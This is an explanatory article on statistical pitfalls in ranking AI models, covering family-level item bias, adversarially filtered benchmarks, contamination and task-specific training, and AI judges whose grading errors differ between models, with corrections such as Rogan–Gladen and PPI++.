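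Researchers can't observe a model's ability θ or a question's difficulty b directly, so they estimate both from a table of which model answered which question correctly. The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so adding one unit to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged.

### Questions that are easier for one group at equal ability

In *differential item functioning* (DIF), a question is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. For AI models, the groups can be families, such as Qwen and Llama. One can add a family effect δ to the formula:

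P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a(θ − b) + δ)))

Measurement invariance requires δ to be zero for every family. If δ is 0.5 for Qwen and −0.5 for Llama, two models that would otherwise each have a 50% chance of answering correctly have a 62% chance (Qwen) and a 38% chance (Llama). This is *uniform* DIF because each family's δ is the same at every level of ability. In *non-uniform* DIF, the advantage depends on ability, so a question might favour Qwen among weak models and Llama among strong ones.

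Raw success rates do not reveal differential item functioning (DIF). If 80% of Qwen models and 60% of Llama models answer a question correctly, the Qwen models may simply be better overall. The traditional solution is to compare test-takers with the same total score, but that score includes the suspect questions. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes how analysts at the Educational Testing Service deal with this: they look for DIF once, remove the questions with high DIF from the total score, and repeat the analysis.

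The repetition helps only if most of the questions are unbiased. If every question gave Qwen models the same half-unit bonus, the models would all appear half a unit more able, and no question would stand out. A DIF analysis can therefore find questions whose bias differs from that of the rest of the benchmark, but it cannot find a bias that all the questions share. Chen, Li and colleagues note that many methods need several questions already known to be free of DIF, and benchmark designers rarely have such a list.

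### How a few questions reverse two close models

Consider a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Half favour neither family, and the rest favour either A's family or B's.

| Questions | Number | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour neither family | 500 | 350 (70%) | 355 (71%) |
| Favour A's family | 250 | 190 (76%) | 165 (66%) |
| Favour B's family | 250 | 160 (64%) | 175 (70%) |
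| All | 1,000 | 700 (70.0%) | 695 (69.5%) |

A leads by half a point on the full benchmark, but B leads by a point on the questions that favour neither family. At the same success rates, adding 100 more questions that favour B's family would also put B ahead, with 765 correct answers to A's 764.

A reversal like this is not enough to show a family effect, because a shorter test is noisier and removing a random half of the questions would also reverse some close pairs. The number of reversals from removing high-DIF questions should be compared with the number from removing the same number of questions at random.

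### The test on five benchmarks

Zheng and Yang made that comparison using models' published answers to individual questions from five benchmarks. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of it. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) collects difficult reasoning tasks, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The benchmarks had 1,267 to 14,042 questions each, and 1,823 to 5,000 models had answered each benchmark. Zheng and Yang sorted the models by name into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

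A single ability score per model would have produced spurious DIF. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in law looks suspiciously good at every mathematics question when compared with models of the same overall ability. Zheng and Yang therefore gave each model several abilities and each question a weight for each ability. Their formula for the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) is

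log-odds = a_i · θ_m + b_i + δ_if

where a_i and θ_m are now lists of numbers, b_i is how *easy* question i is, and δ_if is the remaining advantage of family f on that question. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. They estimated the abilities without using the family labels, and chose the smallest number of abilities that predicted held-out answers nearly as well as the best. This number ranged from 8 for WinoGrande to 128 for BBH and MMLU. Only then did they estimate the family effects, with a penalty that shrinks effects supported by little evidence.

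They rated each question by the gap between the families it favoured most and least. Within every subject and difficulty band, they kept the half of the questions with the smallest gaps, and they weighted these so that each subject and band counted as much as before. Without this step, the low-DIF test might have contained, say, less law and more chemistry. They repeated the selection three times, each time estimating the models' abilities from the remaining questions.

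Zheng and Yang split the models by owner, the person or organisation that had uploaded them, so that the question selection would not fit quirks of the models it would later rank. Models from half the owners determined which questions to keep, and models from the other half took the resulting test. Then the halves swapped roles. For the rankings, each owner contributed one model per family. As a control, they drew 1,000 random tests with the same number of questions from each subject and band.

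The table shows how often two models from different families and owners swapped ranks when their scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed by low-DIF test | Reversed by typical random test | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
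| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

In the first four benchmarks, the low-DIF test reversed more close pairs than any of the 1,000 random tests did. On MMLU-Pro, the reversal rate was close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall rankings still changed little. Their Kendall correlation (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was between .900 and .948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversed.

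The effect extends to gaps wider than one point. Among all MMLU-Pro pairs within five points, the low-DIF test reversed 23.6% of them, compared with 4.5% for a typical random test. The four positive results also held when Zheng and Yang left out each family in turn, took fewer models from each owner, or excluded models whose names suggested they were merged or adapted from others.

WinoGrande is the exception, although its questions also favour particular families. Zheng and Yang estimated the family effects separately in each half of the owners, and the two sets of estimates agreed more than chance would predict on all five benchmarks. Consistent DIF therefore does not always change the ranking. WinoGrande's small size may also hide an effect, since using a random half of its 1,267 questions already reverses the order of a third of the close pairs.

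No model family scored higher on the low-DIF version of every benchmark. Gemma models scored 2.0 points higher on the low-DIF version of MMLU than on the full benchmark, but 0.5 points lower on the low-DIF version of HellaSwag. The same correction to Gemma's scores therefore wouldn't work for both benchmarks.

### Bias or ability

The low-DIF ranking is not necessarily more accurate than the full-benchmark ranking. Because the low-DIF test contains half of the questions in each subject and band, a model's full score is almost exactly the average of its scores on the two halves. If two models tie on the full benchmark and one leads by two points on the low-DIF half, the other must lead by about two points on the rest. A high rate of reversals therefore shows that the two halves measure different things, but not which one is the better measure. For example, in a follow-up, Zheng and Yang replaced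 every low-DIF question they could with a partner from outside the selection, and the resulting test reversed 43.0% of the close pairs on MMLU, slightly more than the low-DIF test had.

Researchers also disagree about what DIF means. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) attributes it to bias or ambiguity in the question, independent of the ability the test is meant to measure. Zieky writes that DIF is "NOT synonymous with bias". He gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching people by total score mostly matches them on algebra, so a fair geometry question can show DIF if one group knows more geometry. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, calls it *item impact* when the groups really differ in the ability being measured, and *item bias* when the cause is irrelevant to the test's purpose.

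Zheng and Yang side with Zieky and do not call their high-DIF questions unfair. Estimating many abilities should deal with the geometry problem, but they acknowledge that some differences in ability may remain. In five of their ten selections, prediction was still best with the largest number of abilities they could try, although their rule chose a smaller number. The size of the effect also depends on how they adjusted for ability. Their main method was a fast approximation, and when they fitted the formula directly, the excess shrank:

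| Benchmark | Main analysis | Formula fitted directly | Pairs within one family |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 28.6 | 23.1 | 10.5 |
| BBH | 16.9 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| MMLU | 24.4 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| HellaSwag | 19.5 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| WinoGrande | −0.9 | 2.7 | −0.8 |

All four results remain positive under the direct fit, but the excess on BBH and MMLU shrinks by more than half. An excess therefore seems well established for these four benchmarks, but its exact size is uncertain.

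In the last column, which uses the main method, two models from the *same* family also swap ranks more often under the low-DIF test than under a random one, by about 10 points. Family membership can't favour either model, so part of the main result must have another cause. Perhaps the high-DIF questions draw on abilities that vary within families as well as between them. Zheng and Yang also count any model with "Llama" in its name as a Llama model, which may group quite different models together. They attribute only the additional reversals in cross-family pairs, between 6.7 and 18.0 points, to differences between families. They added this analysis after seeing the main results.

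They then tried to hold ability constant by exchanging low-DIF questions for others that needed nearly the same mix of abilities, but they found almost no matches. Under a strict definition of similarity, the questions with a match carried less than 0.25% of the weight on MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU, and MMLU had only one matching pair. Close matches should be rare when dozens of abilities have to match at once, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of question differ in nature. But it means nobody has yet separated the family effect from ability on these benchmarks.

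Labelling the questions by content did not help explain the high DIF either. Two language models, which did not know which questions had high DIF, labelled 250 high-DIF questions and 250 comparable ones for ten kinds of content, such as formal rules, wordplay and negation. No kind was reliably more or less common among the high-DIF questions. The largest difference one model found was 9.6 points, for reasoning about space and time, but the other model found a difference of 0.8 points for the same category. Nobody checked the labels against human experts, and ten broad categories could easily miss something narrower. Test developers have had similar trouble with human exams. Zumbo quotes the psychometrician William Angoff, who wrote in 1993 that they often could not explain why perfectly reasonable questions had large DIF values.

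One result weakly suggests that the differences reflect ability. Zheng and Yang identified the subjects and tasks on which each family did unusually well or badly in one half of the owners, then checked them in the other half. The direction was the same in 58 of 60 cases. A family that is better at a whole subject has probably had more or better training in it, whereas odd wording would be more likely to affect scattered questions. However, the same pattern would appear if questions from that subject had leaked into the family's training data.

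### How many models the method needs

AI benchmarks are often taken by only a few dozen models, while exams for people may have many thousands of test-takers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmarks under 18,000 sets of conditions and compared four ways of fitting item response theory (IRT) models. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable results for both questions and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

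Zheng and Yang are less exposed to this problem than most, since they had thousands of models and their main method assumes no particular distribution of abilities. Someone comparing two new commercial models is in a worse position, because a company may have only a handful of comparable models. Suppose that about half of the models in each family answer a question correctly. With 20 models per family, the standard error of the gap between the families on that question is about 16 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a true gap of 10 points. With 1,000 models per family, the standard error is about 2 points.

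Adding more questions to a benchmark would not solve the problem of questions that favour one model family. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) finds that more questions improve estimates of the models' abilities, but that improving estimates of the questions' properties requires more models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its estimates of difficulty from 12 models barely changed when the researchers removed any one model, and the average correlation with the original estimates was at least 0.97. But a high correlation was expected, because 11 of the 12 models were the same each time. A stable estimate of difficulty across all models is also weak evidence of whether a question is harder for one family.

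### Why deleting the questions can delete the difference

Suppose a developer has trained model B's family heavily in chemistry. A benchmark of 1,000 questions includes 50 on chemistry, and models A and B each answer 665 of the other 950 correctly. On chemistry, B gets 45 right and A gets 25, so B leads by 71% to 69% overall. The chemistry questions will show high DIF because B's family does much better on them than on the rest of the test. Deleting them leaves the models tied at 70% and hides the only difference between them, which is a missed distinctive in the terms used for dictionaries. The more questions an evaluator deletes for high DIF, the less the benchmark can show about what sets one family apart.

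Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed scores on many benchmarks and found one dominant dimension, general capability, and a much weaker second one. The five models that scored highest on the second dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Skill at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, raised a model's score on this dimension, while skill in vision and very hard mathematics lowered it. Epoch AI attributes this pattern to Anthropic's priorities. The dimension was only borderline significant, but if it is real, an evaluator who removed every test that favoured Claude over models of equal general capability would remove tests of what Anthropic had worked on.

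Sometimes the aim of a DIF analysis is to find the high-DIF questions themselves. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* uses DIF to find exam questions that chatbots and students answer differently, so that teachers can see where an exam is most open to cheating.

Exam designers do not automatically delete such questions either. Zieky's example is a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men of equal overall ability. It is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. The Educational Testing Service avoids questions with the highest DIF values but allows one if the test needs it to cover its subject. A second reviewer must confirm this, and the test's developers must separately explain why the difference is not unfair. This procedure depends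 on a written account of what the test should measure, and many AI benchmarks are described only as tests of something as broad as "reasoning" or "knowledge".

An evaluator can report the score with and without the high-DIF questions. If both scores rank the models in the same order, the dispute over bias and ability does not affect the ranking. If the order changes, readers can see that the lead depends on which questions are included. Zheng and Yang recommend this kind of check for any lead under one point. The check requires the models' answers to individual questions, which is one reason *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish them.

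When the order does change, new questions are needed to find out why. B's 45 correct answers in chemistry would look the same whether its developer had taught it chemistry or those 50 questions had been in its training data. Chemistry questions that neither model has seen would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that knows chemistry should keep most of its lead on them.

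## Test questions chosen against one model or seen by it in training

Test questions that neither model has seen are a fair test only if nobody used one of the models to choose them. Benchmark designers often try candidate questions on an existing model and keep the ones it gets wrong, because they want a test that current models can't already pass. This practice, called *adversarial filtering*, gives the filter model a low score by construction and also lowers the scores of models that make similar mistakes. In contrast, a model scores higher if its training data included the test questions, or if it had more practice than the other model at the same kind of task.

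### How a filter changes the scores

Suppose models A and B each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a designer keeps only the 500 that A gets wrong. A scores 0% on the new test. B's score depends on how far its mistakes overlap with A's:

B's score = 1 − (share of A's failures that B also fails)

B scores 50% on the remaining questions if its errors are independent of A's, but only 20% if it fails 80% of the questions that A fails.

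The filter can also bias a comparison that doesn't involve A. Let B be the model whose errors are independent of A's, and let C be a model that fails 80% of the questions A fails. B and C scored the same on the full set of questions, but B leads by 30 points on the filtered test. C scores lower only because its failures overlap more with A's. A later version of A, or a model with similar training data, would probably have the same disadvantage.

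A's score rises above zero if it retakes the filtered test, because its answers vary between attempts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, A always answers 400 correctly, always fails another 400, and has an even chance on each of the other 200. During filtering it fails about 500 questions, including about 100 of the uncertain ones, and these 500 become the test. When A takes that test later, it answers about 50 of the 100 uncertain questions correctly and scores about 10%, although the model hasn't changed.

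### One test filtered by eighteen models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues measured these effects with 18 language models of the time, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They used four datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. To filter a dataset with a model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions, then removed the questions that enough of the classifiers got right. They filtered each dataset once with each model and scored all 18 models on every version.

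Stronger filter models produced harder tests for every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this variation is noise, because a few questions can change the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%.

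When the tested model and the filter model came from the same pretrained base, all but the weakest tested models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. Noise can't explain this, because it would have moved some of them up. Phang and colleagues had trained the tested version separately from the version in the filter, so these models fell because they resembled the filter model, as C did in the example.

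Filtering also selected questions on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each question in the two sentence datasets, and they agreed less on the questions that survived stronger filters. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but filtering would increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions are mislabelled, and a model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly. It fails 97 of those and, if it gives the true answer to the 30 mislabelled questions, is marked wrong on them too. A filter that keeps only the questions marked wrong would then produce a test in which 24% of the labels are wrong, compared with 3% in the original.

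Some designers instead ask people to write questions until a model fails. For one such dataset, ANLI, the writers worked against RoBERTa-Large in two of the three rounds. Most models scored about as well as random guessing on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse, which difficulty alone would not explain. Phang and colleagues could examine only two models that had served as targets, so they draw no firm conclusion about human-written tests. They recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model that filtered it.

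### SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Designers of more recent benchmarks have used similar filters. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) that the question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models and could continue with a question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the data collection, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Later the team replaced one version with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that some easier questions would get through.

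Keeping questions that produce at least one wrong answer in four is a much milder filter than keeping only failures. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, a question has a 34% chance of passing the filter. At 50%, the chance is 94%. The rule therefore mainly removes questions that these models almost always answer correctly, and GPT-4o still scored 38.2% on the finished test. Low scores on such a test are still easy to misread. The Decoder (2024) corrected its report on SimpleQA because the scores describe performance on especially difficult questions, not how often the models are right in general.

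Wei and colleagues recognised that the test might be hard only for GPT-4o, so they also ran Anthropic's Claude models on it as a "sanity check". Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, and they concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general. However, the filtering could still have lowered GPT-4o's score more than Claude's. GPT-4o's 9.3-point lead might have been larger on unfiltered questions, but this can't be checked without the discarded ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also guessed less often, declining to answer 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. It was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, and GPT-4o on 38.0%.

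*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the test, offers some evidence about the filter. Haas, Yona and colleagues removed near-duplicates, corrected answers and rebalanced topics, leaving 1,000 questions. When several questions relied on the same web page, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed, and they used the same three models in later steps. They then compared 13 models' scores on the old and new versions, using a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones.

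Three models scored significantly lower on the new version: GPT-4o by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.4. GPT-4o was one of the filter models, and the two Claude models are successors of another. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9 points. A penalty for resembling the filter models would produce this pattern, but Haas and colleagues do not attribute it to the filter. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor of the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points, which was not significant. The other revisions could also have affected models differently, especially the removal of 809 questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' crawlers.

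Differences in guessing make these scores even harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling every model to give its best guess and retired the earlier scores.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects. The benchmark used a stricter filter. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the organisers discarded a question if leading models answered it correctly, or if they beat random guessing on a multiple-choice question. A $500,000 prize fund gave contributors a reason to find questions that the models would fail.

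The exam's design therefore partly ensured very low scores for the models of late 2024. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* lists five models tested at launch, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which scored highest at 8.3%. By February 2026 the highest score was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. A new model with the same ability as the filter models but different mistakes would have scored above them, so the first few points of improvement are poor evidence of progress. A rise of 40 points is far too large to explain this way. The filter is a more serious problem for close comparisons between a model used in it and one that was not.

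### Seeing the questions and practising the task

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them. If a model would otherwise answer a share *s* of the questions correctly and has memorised a random share *c* of the test, its score is

s + c(1 − s)

Memorising 10% of the test raises one model's score from 60% to 64%, but raises a stronger model's score only from 90% to 91%. Equal contamination helps the weaker model more, so it does not cancel out when the two are compared.

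Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that these searches miss paraphrased ones. It adds that information about a test can also reach a model without any copying, if developers repeatedly check versions of the model against the test and the results begin to guide development. Outsiders can usually only suspect contamination, as Epoch AI does for Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified.

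A model can also have an advantage without having seen any test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term *training on the test task* for any use of knowledge about a test during training. This is like a student practising on past exam papers, whereas contamination is like seeing the exam in advance. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some developers add questions and answers to the pretraining data, and others choose the mixture of training text that gives better benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default keeps the top 10% of the text.

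Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, when developers had begun to report such practices. Newer models might score higher simply because their developers used more computing power, so the researchers fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

where r is the score from random guessing, C is the computation used in training, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The researchers estimated θ first for the models as released, then after giving every model the same extra training. For multiple-choice tests this was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, about 600,000 mathematics problems.

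| Test | Gap as released, in points | Gap after the same training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, without listed options | 0.8 | |
| ARC, without listed options | 0.1 | |
| HellaSwag, without listed options | 1.2 | |

The last three rows help separate practice from contamination. In these versions, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation. The newer models had no significant lead in this format. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats, so their advantage on MMLU probably came from being better at multiple-choice questions rather than knowing more.

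The researchers also produced a similar gap on purpose by giving older models the extra training. The trained versions outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the newer models' real lead. Further training for both groups reduced each gap to 0.6 points.

The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the test. If the newer models had learned more mathematics, teaching the older ones the same mathematics would also close the gap. The result would then show how easily the older models can catch up, not that they were equally good before the extra training.

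The adjustment also changed comparisons between model families. As released, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 and Pythia on both MMLU and GSM8K for the same amount of computation, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After all three families received the same training, their scores rose with computation in nearly the same way, and none was clearly better.

### Training every model before the test

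Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this adjustment into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that came with training questions. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and then tested each copy on that benchmark.

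The rankings agreed much more after training. The average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%, ignoring ties. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the rankings from the two mathematics tests had a correlation of only 0.55 for the models as released, compared with 0.84 after training.

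Agreement does not prove that the new rankings are more accurate, since training every model on chemistry could hide one model's real lead in the subject. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how well each model, before the extra training, predicted encyclopedia articles, forum posts and scientific papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in any model's training data. Among models without instruction training, the resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after the extra training, so that training seems to have revealed an existing order. Among instruction-trained models, the correlation was only 0.51.

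The choice of training data can also distort a comparison. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by over 16% depending on the collection. A difference that large could reverse a close comparison if the data suit one model better than another.

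Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question, then on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, treating the answer it gives most often as correct. To check that models were not just adapting to individual questions, they let the models practise on only half of the test. The models scored almost the same on both halves.

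They applied the method to a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and to versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In the original papers' results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the Qwen model. After the practice, that lead almost disappeared. Some of the 27 points may come from differences in how the original tests were run. One version that had learned from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, which suggests that the method does not simply make all models equal.

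### Potential and performance as released

These methods compare models after further training, so they do not measure how well a model performs as released. Suppose A scores 75% and B 60% as released, and both score 78% after the same training. Someone who plans to use the models unchanged should prefer A, because B fails more of the questions. A hospital that will train its chosen model on its own records has no such reason to prefer A. Zhang and colleagues say their method measures a model's *potential* and should complement ordinary testing, not replace it.

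The objection correctly describes what the methods measure, but it does not show that the ordinary score measures knowledge well. Few people give a model four lettered options when they want to know something. If A's 15-point lead comes only from more practice with that format, it may be of little use even to someone who never trains A further.

Training before testing is also often impractical. Many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and some companies do not make it easy for outsiders to train their commercial models. An evaluator can instead ask the same questions in a second format. If A's lead appears with lettered options and disappears with open answers, it probably reflects practice at multiple choice.

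## An AI judge that grades one model more accurately than the other

Open answers remove the advantage of practice at multiple choice, but evaluators often use an AI judge to grade them. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's, it can rank the weaker model first. In a biology test by Fiedler, both judges scored one model more than 11 points below the other when it was actually 4.8 points better. A standard correction for judges' mistakes made the result even less accurate. Some judges favour their own answers, but a more general cause may be that a judge misses the mistakes it would have made itself.

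### From true accuracy to the judge's score

A judge's expected score for a model, p, depends on the model's true accuracy, θ, and on the judge's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of correct and of wrong answers that it grades correctly):

p = θ × sens + (1 − θ) × (1 − spec)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = Jθ + (1 − spec), where J = sens + spec − 1

J is *Youden's J*, a measure of how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose grades are unrelated to correctness, and negative for a judge that passes wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

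If the error rates are the same for models A and B, the term 1 − spec cancels, and

p_A − p_B = J(θ_A − θ_B)

The measured gap is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign as long as J is positive. Each model's score can still be far off. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It overrates every model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates every model above that. A model that is right 30% of the time scores 48%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%.

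If the error rates differ between the models, the gap becomes

p_A − p_B = J_A(θ_A − θ_B) + θ_B(sens_A − sens_B) − (1 − θ_B)(spec_A − spec_B)

The first term is the true gap after shrinking. The second is A's gain if the judge recognises a larger share of A's correct answers than of B's. The third is A's loss if the judge catches a larger share of A's wrong answers than of B's.

Suppose A is right 60% of the time and B 55%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. On 100 questions, it passes 54 of A's 60 correct answers and 4 of its 40 wrong ones, so A scores 58%. It passes 49.5 of B's 55 correct answers and 18 of its 45 wrong ones, so B scores 67.5%. A's true 5-point lead adds 4 points to its measured lead, but the unequal specificity subtracts 13.5, so B scores 9.5 points higher. The judge still grades 83% of the answers correctly, so its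 overall accuracy would be little indication of the problem.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, which solves the formula for θ:

θ = (p + spec − 1) / J

Lee and colleagues recommend this *Rogan–Gladen correction* for AI judges. To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, evaluators need a *calibration set*, a sample of answers graded by people as well as by the judge. In the example, the correction gives (0.58 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 60% for A and (0.675 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 = 55% for B, which are the true values.

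Human grading is expensive. For a judge with 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity that passes 30% of the test answers, Lee and colleagues calculate that a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human-graded answers, even with unlimited test questions. Calibrating the judge once and using the same error rates for every model would reduce this expense. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the calibration set has a different share of correct answers from the test. This requires the judge's grades to depend only on whether an answer is correct.

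In the example, the judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose an evaluator has graded only B's answers and uses the judge's error rates on those answers for both models. B's estimate is still 55%, but A's falls to (0.58 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 = 36%, which doubles B's false lead from 9.5 points to 19.

Fiedler shows why this happens. With shared error rates, the specificity cancels from the corrected gap, which is simply

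(p_A − p_B) / J

Dividing by J undoes the shrinking of the true gap, but it also enlarges the part of the raw gap that comes from unequal grading. That part doubles if J is 0.5 and grows tenfold if J is 0.1. Any method that uses one calibration for both models and recovers the true gap when the judge's error rates are the same for both has to divide by J, so a different formula of this kind would not avoid the problem.

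### A reversed result on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, whose answer key gives the true accuracies. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each question and the model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the test. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in points.

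| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
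| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 | +13.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

The confidence intervals for the raw scores and for the shared correction exclude zero in all four columns, so a reader would have concluded with some confidence that Qwen was better.

In biology, both judges recognised about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers but 98% or 99% of Qwen's. Their specificity was poor for both models, between 35% and 55%, but differed less between them. By the formula above, Mistral Large's unequal sensitivity lowered Gemma 3's result by about 17 points, and its unequal specificity raised it by about 1 point. Favouritism within a model family cannot be the reason, because Gemma 4 rejected Gemma 3's correct answers about as often as Mistral Large did. Some of the rejected answers may have reached the right option through incomplete reasoning, in which case the judges measured a real difference in how the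 models explain themselves, rather than in their accuracy.

The shared correction imitates the common situation where a team has labels for an established model but not for its challenger. Mistral Large's J for Qwen was 0.38, and dividing the raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives roughly −33 points. Using separate error rates for each model removes this bias, but J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09 with Mistral Large as the judge and 0.18 with Gemma 4. Dividing by such small numbers also magnifies random error, and Mistral Large's interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

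*PPI++*, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels instead:

θ = Y + λ(p_test − p_cal)

Y is the model's accuracy on the calibration questions according to the labels, or here the answer key. The bracket contains the judge's score on the test questions minus its score on the calibration questions. Both scores come from the same judge and the same model, so the judge's bias towards that model largely cancels. The weight λ determines how much the judge's scores count, and the value that gives the least random error is approximately

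λ = θ(1 − θ)J / (p(1 − p))

When J is close to zero, so is λ, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels. For Mistral Large grading Gemma 3 in biology, the formula gives a λ of about 0.08, so a 10-point rise in the judge's score would change the estimate by less than a point.

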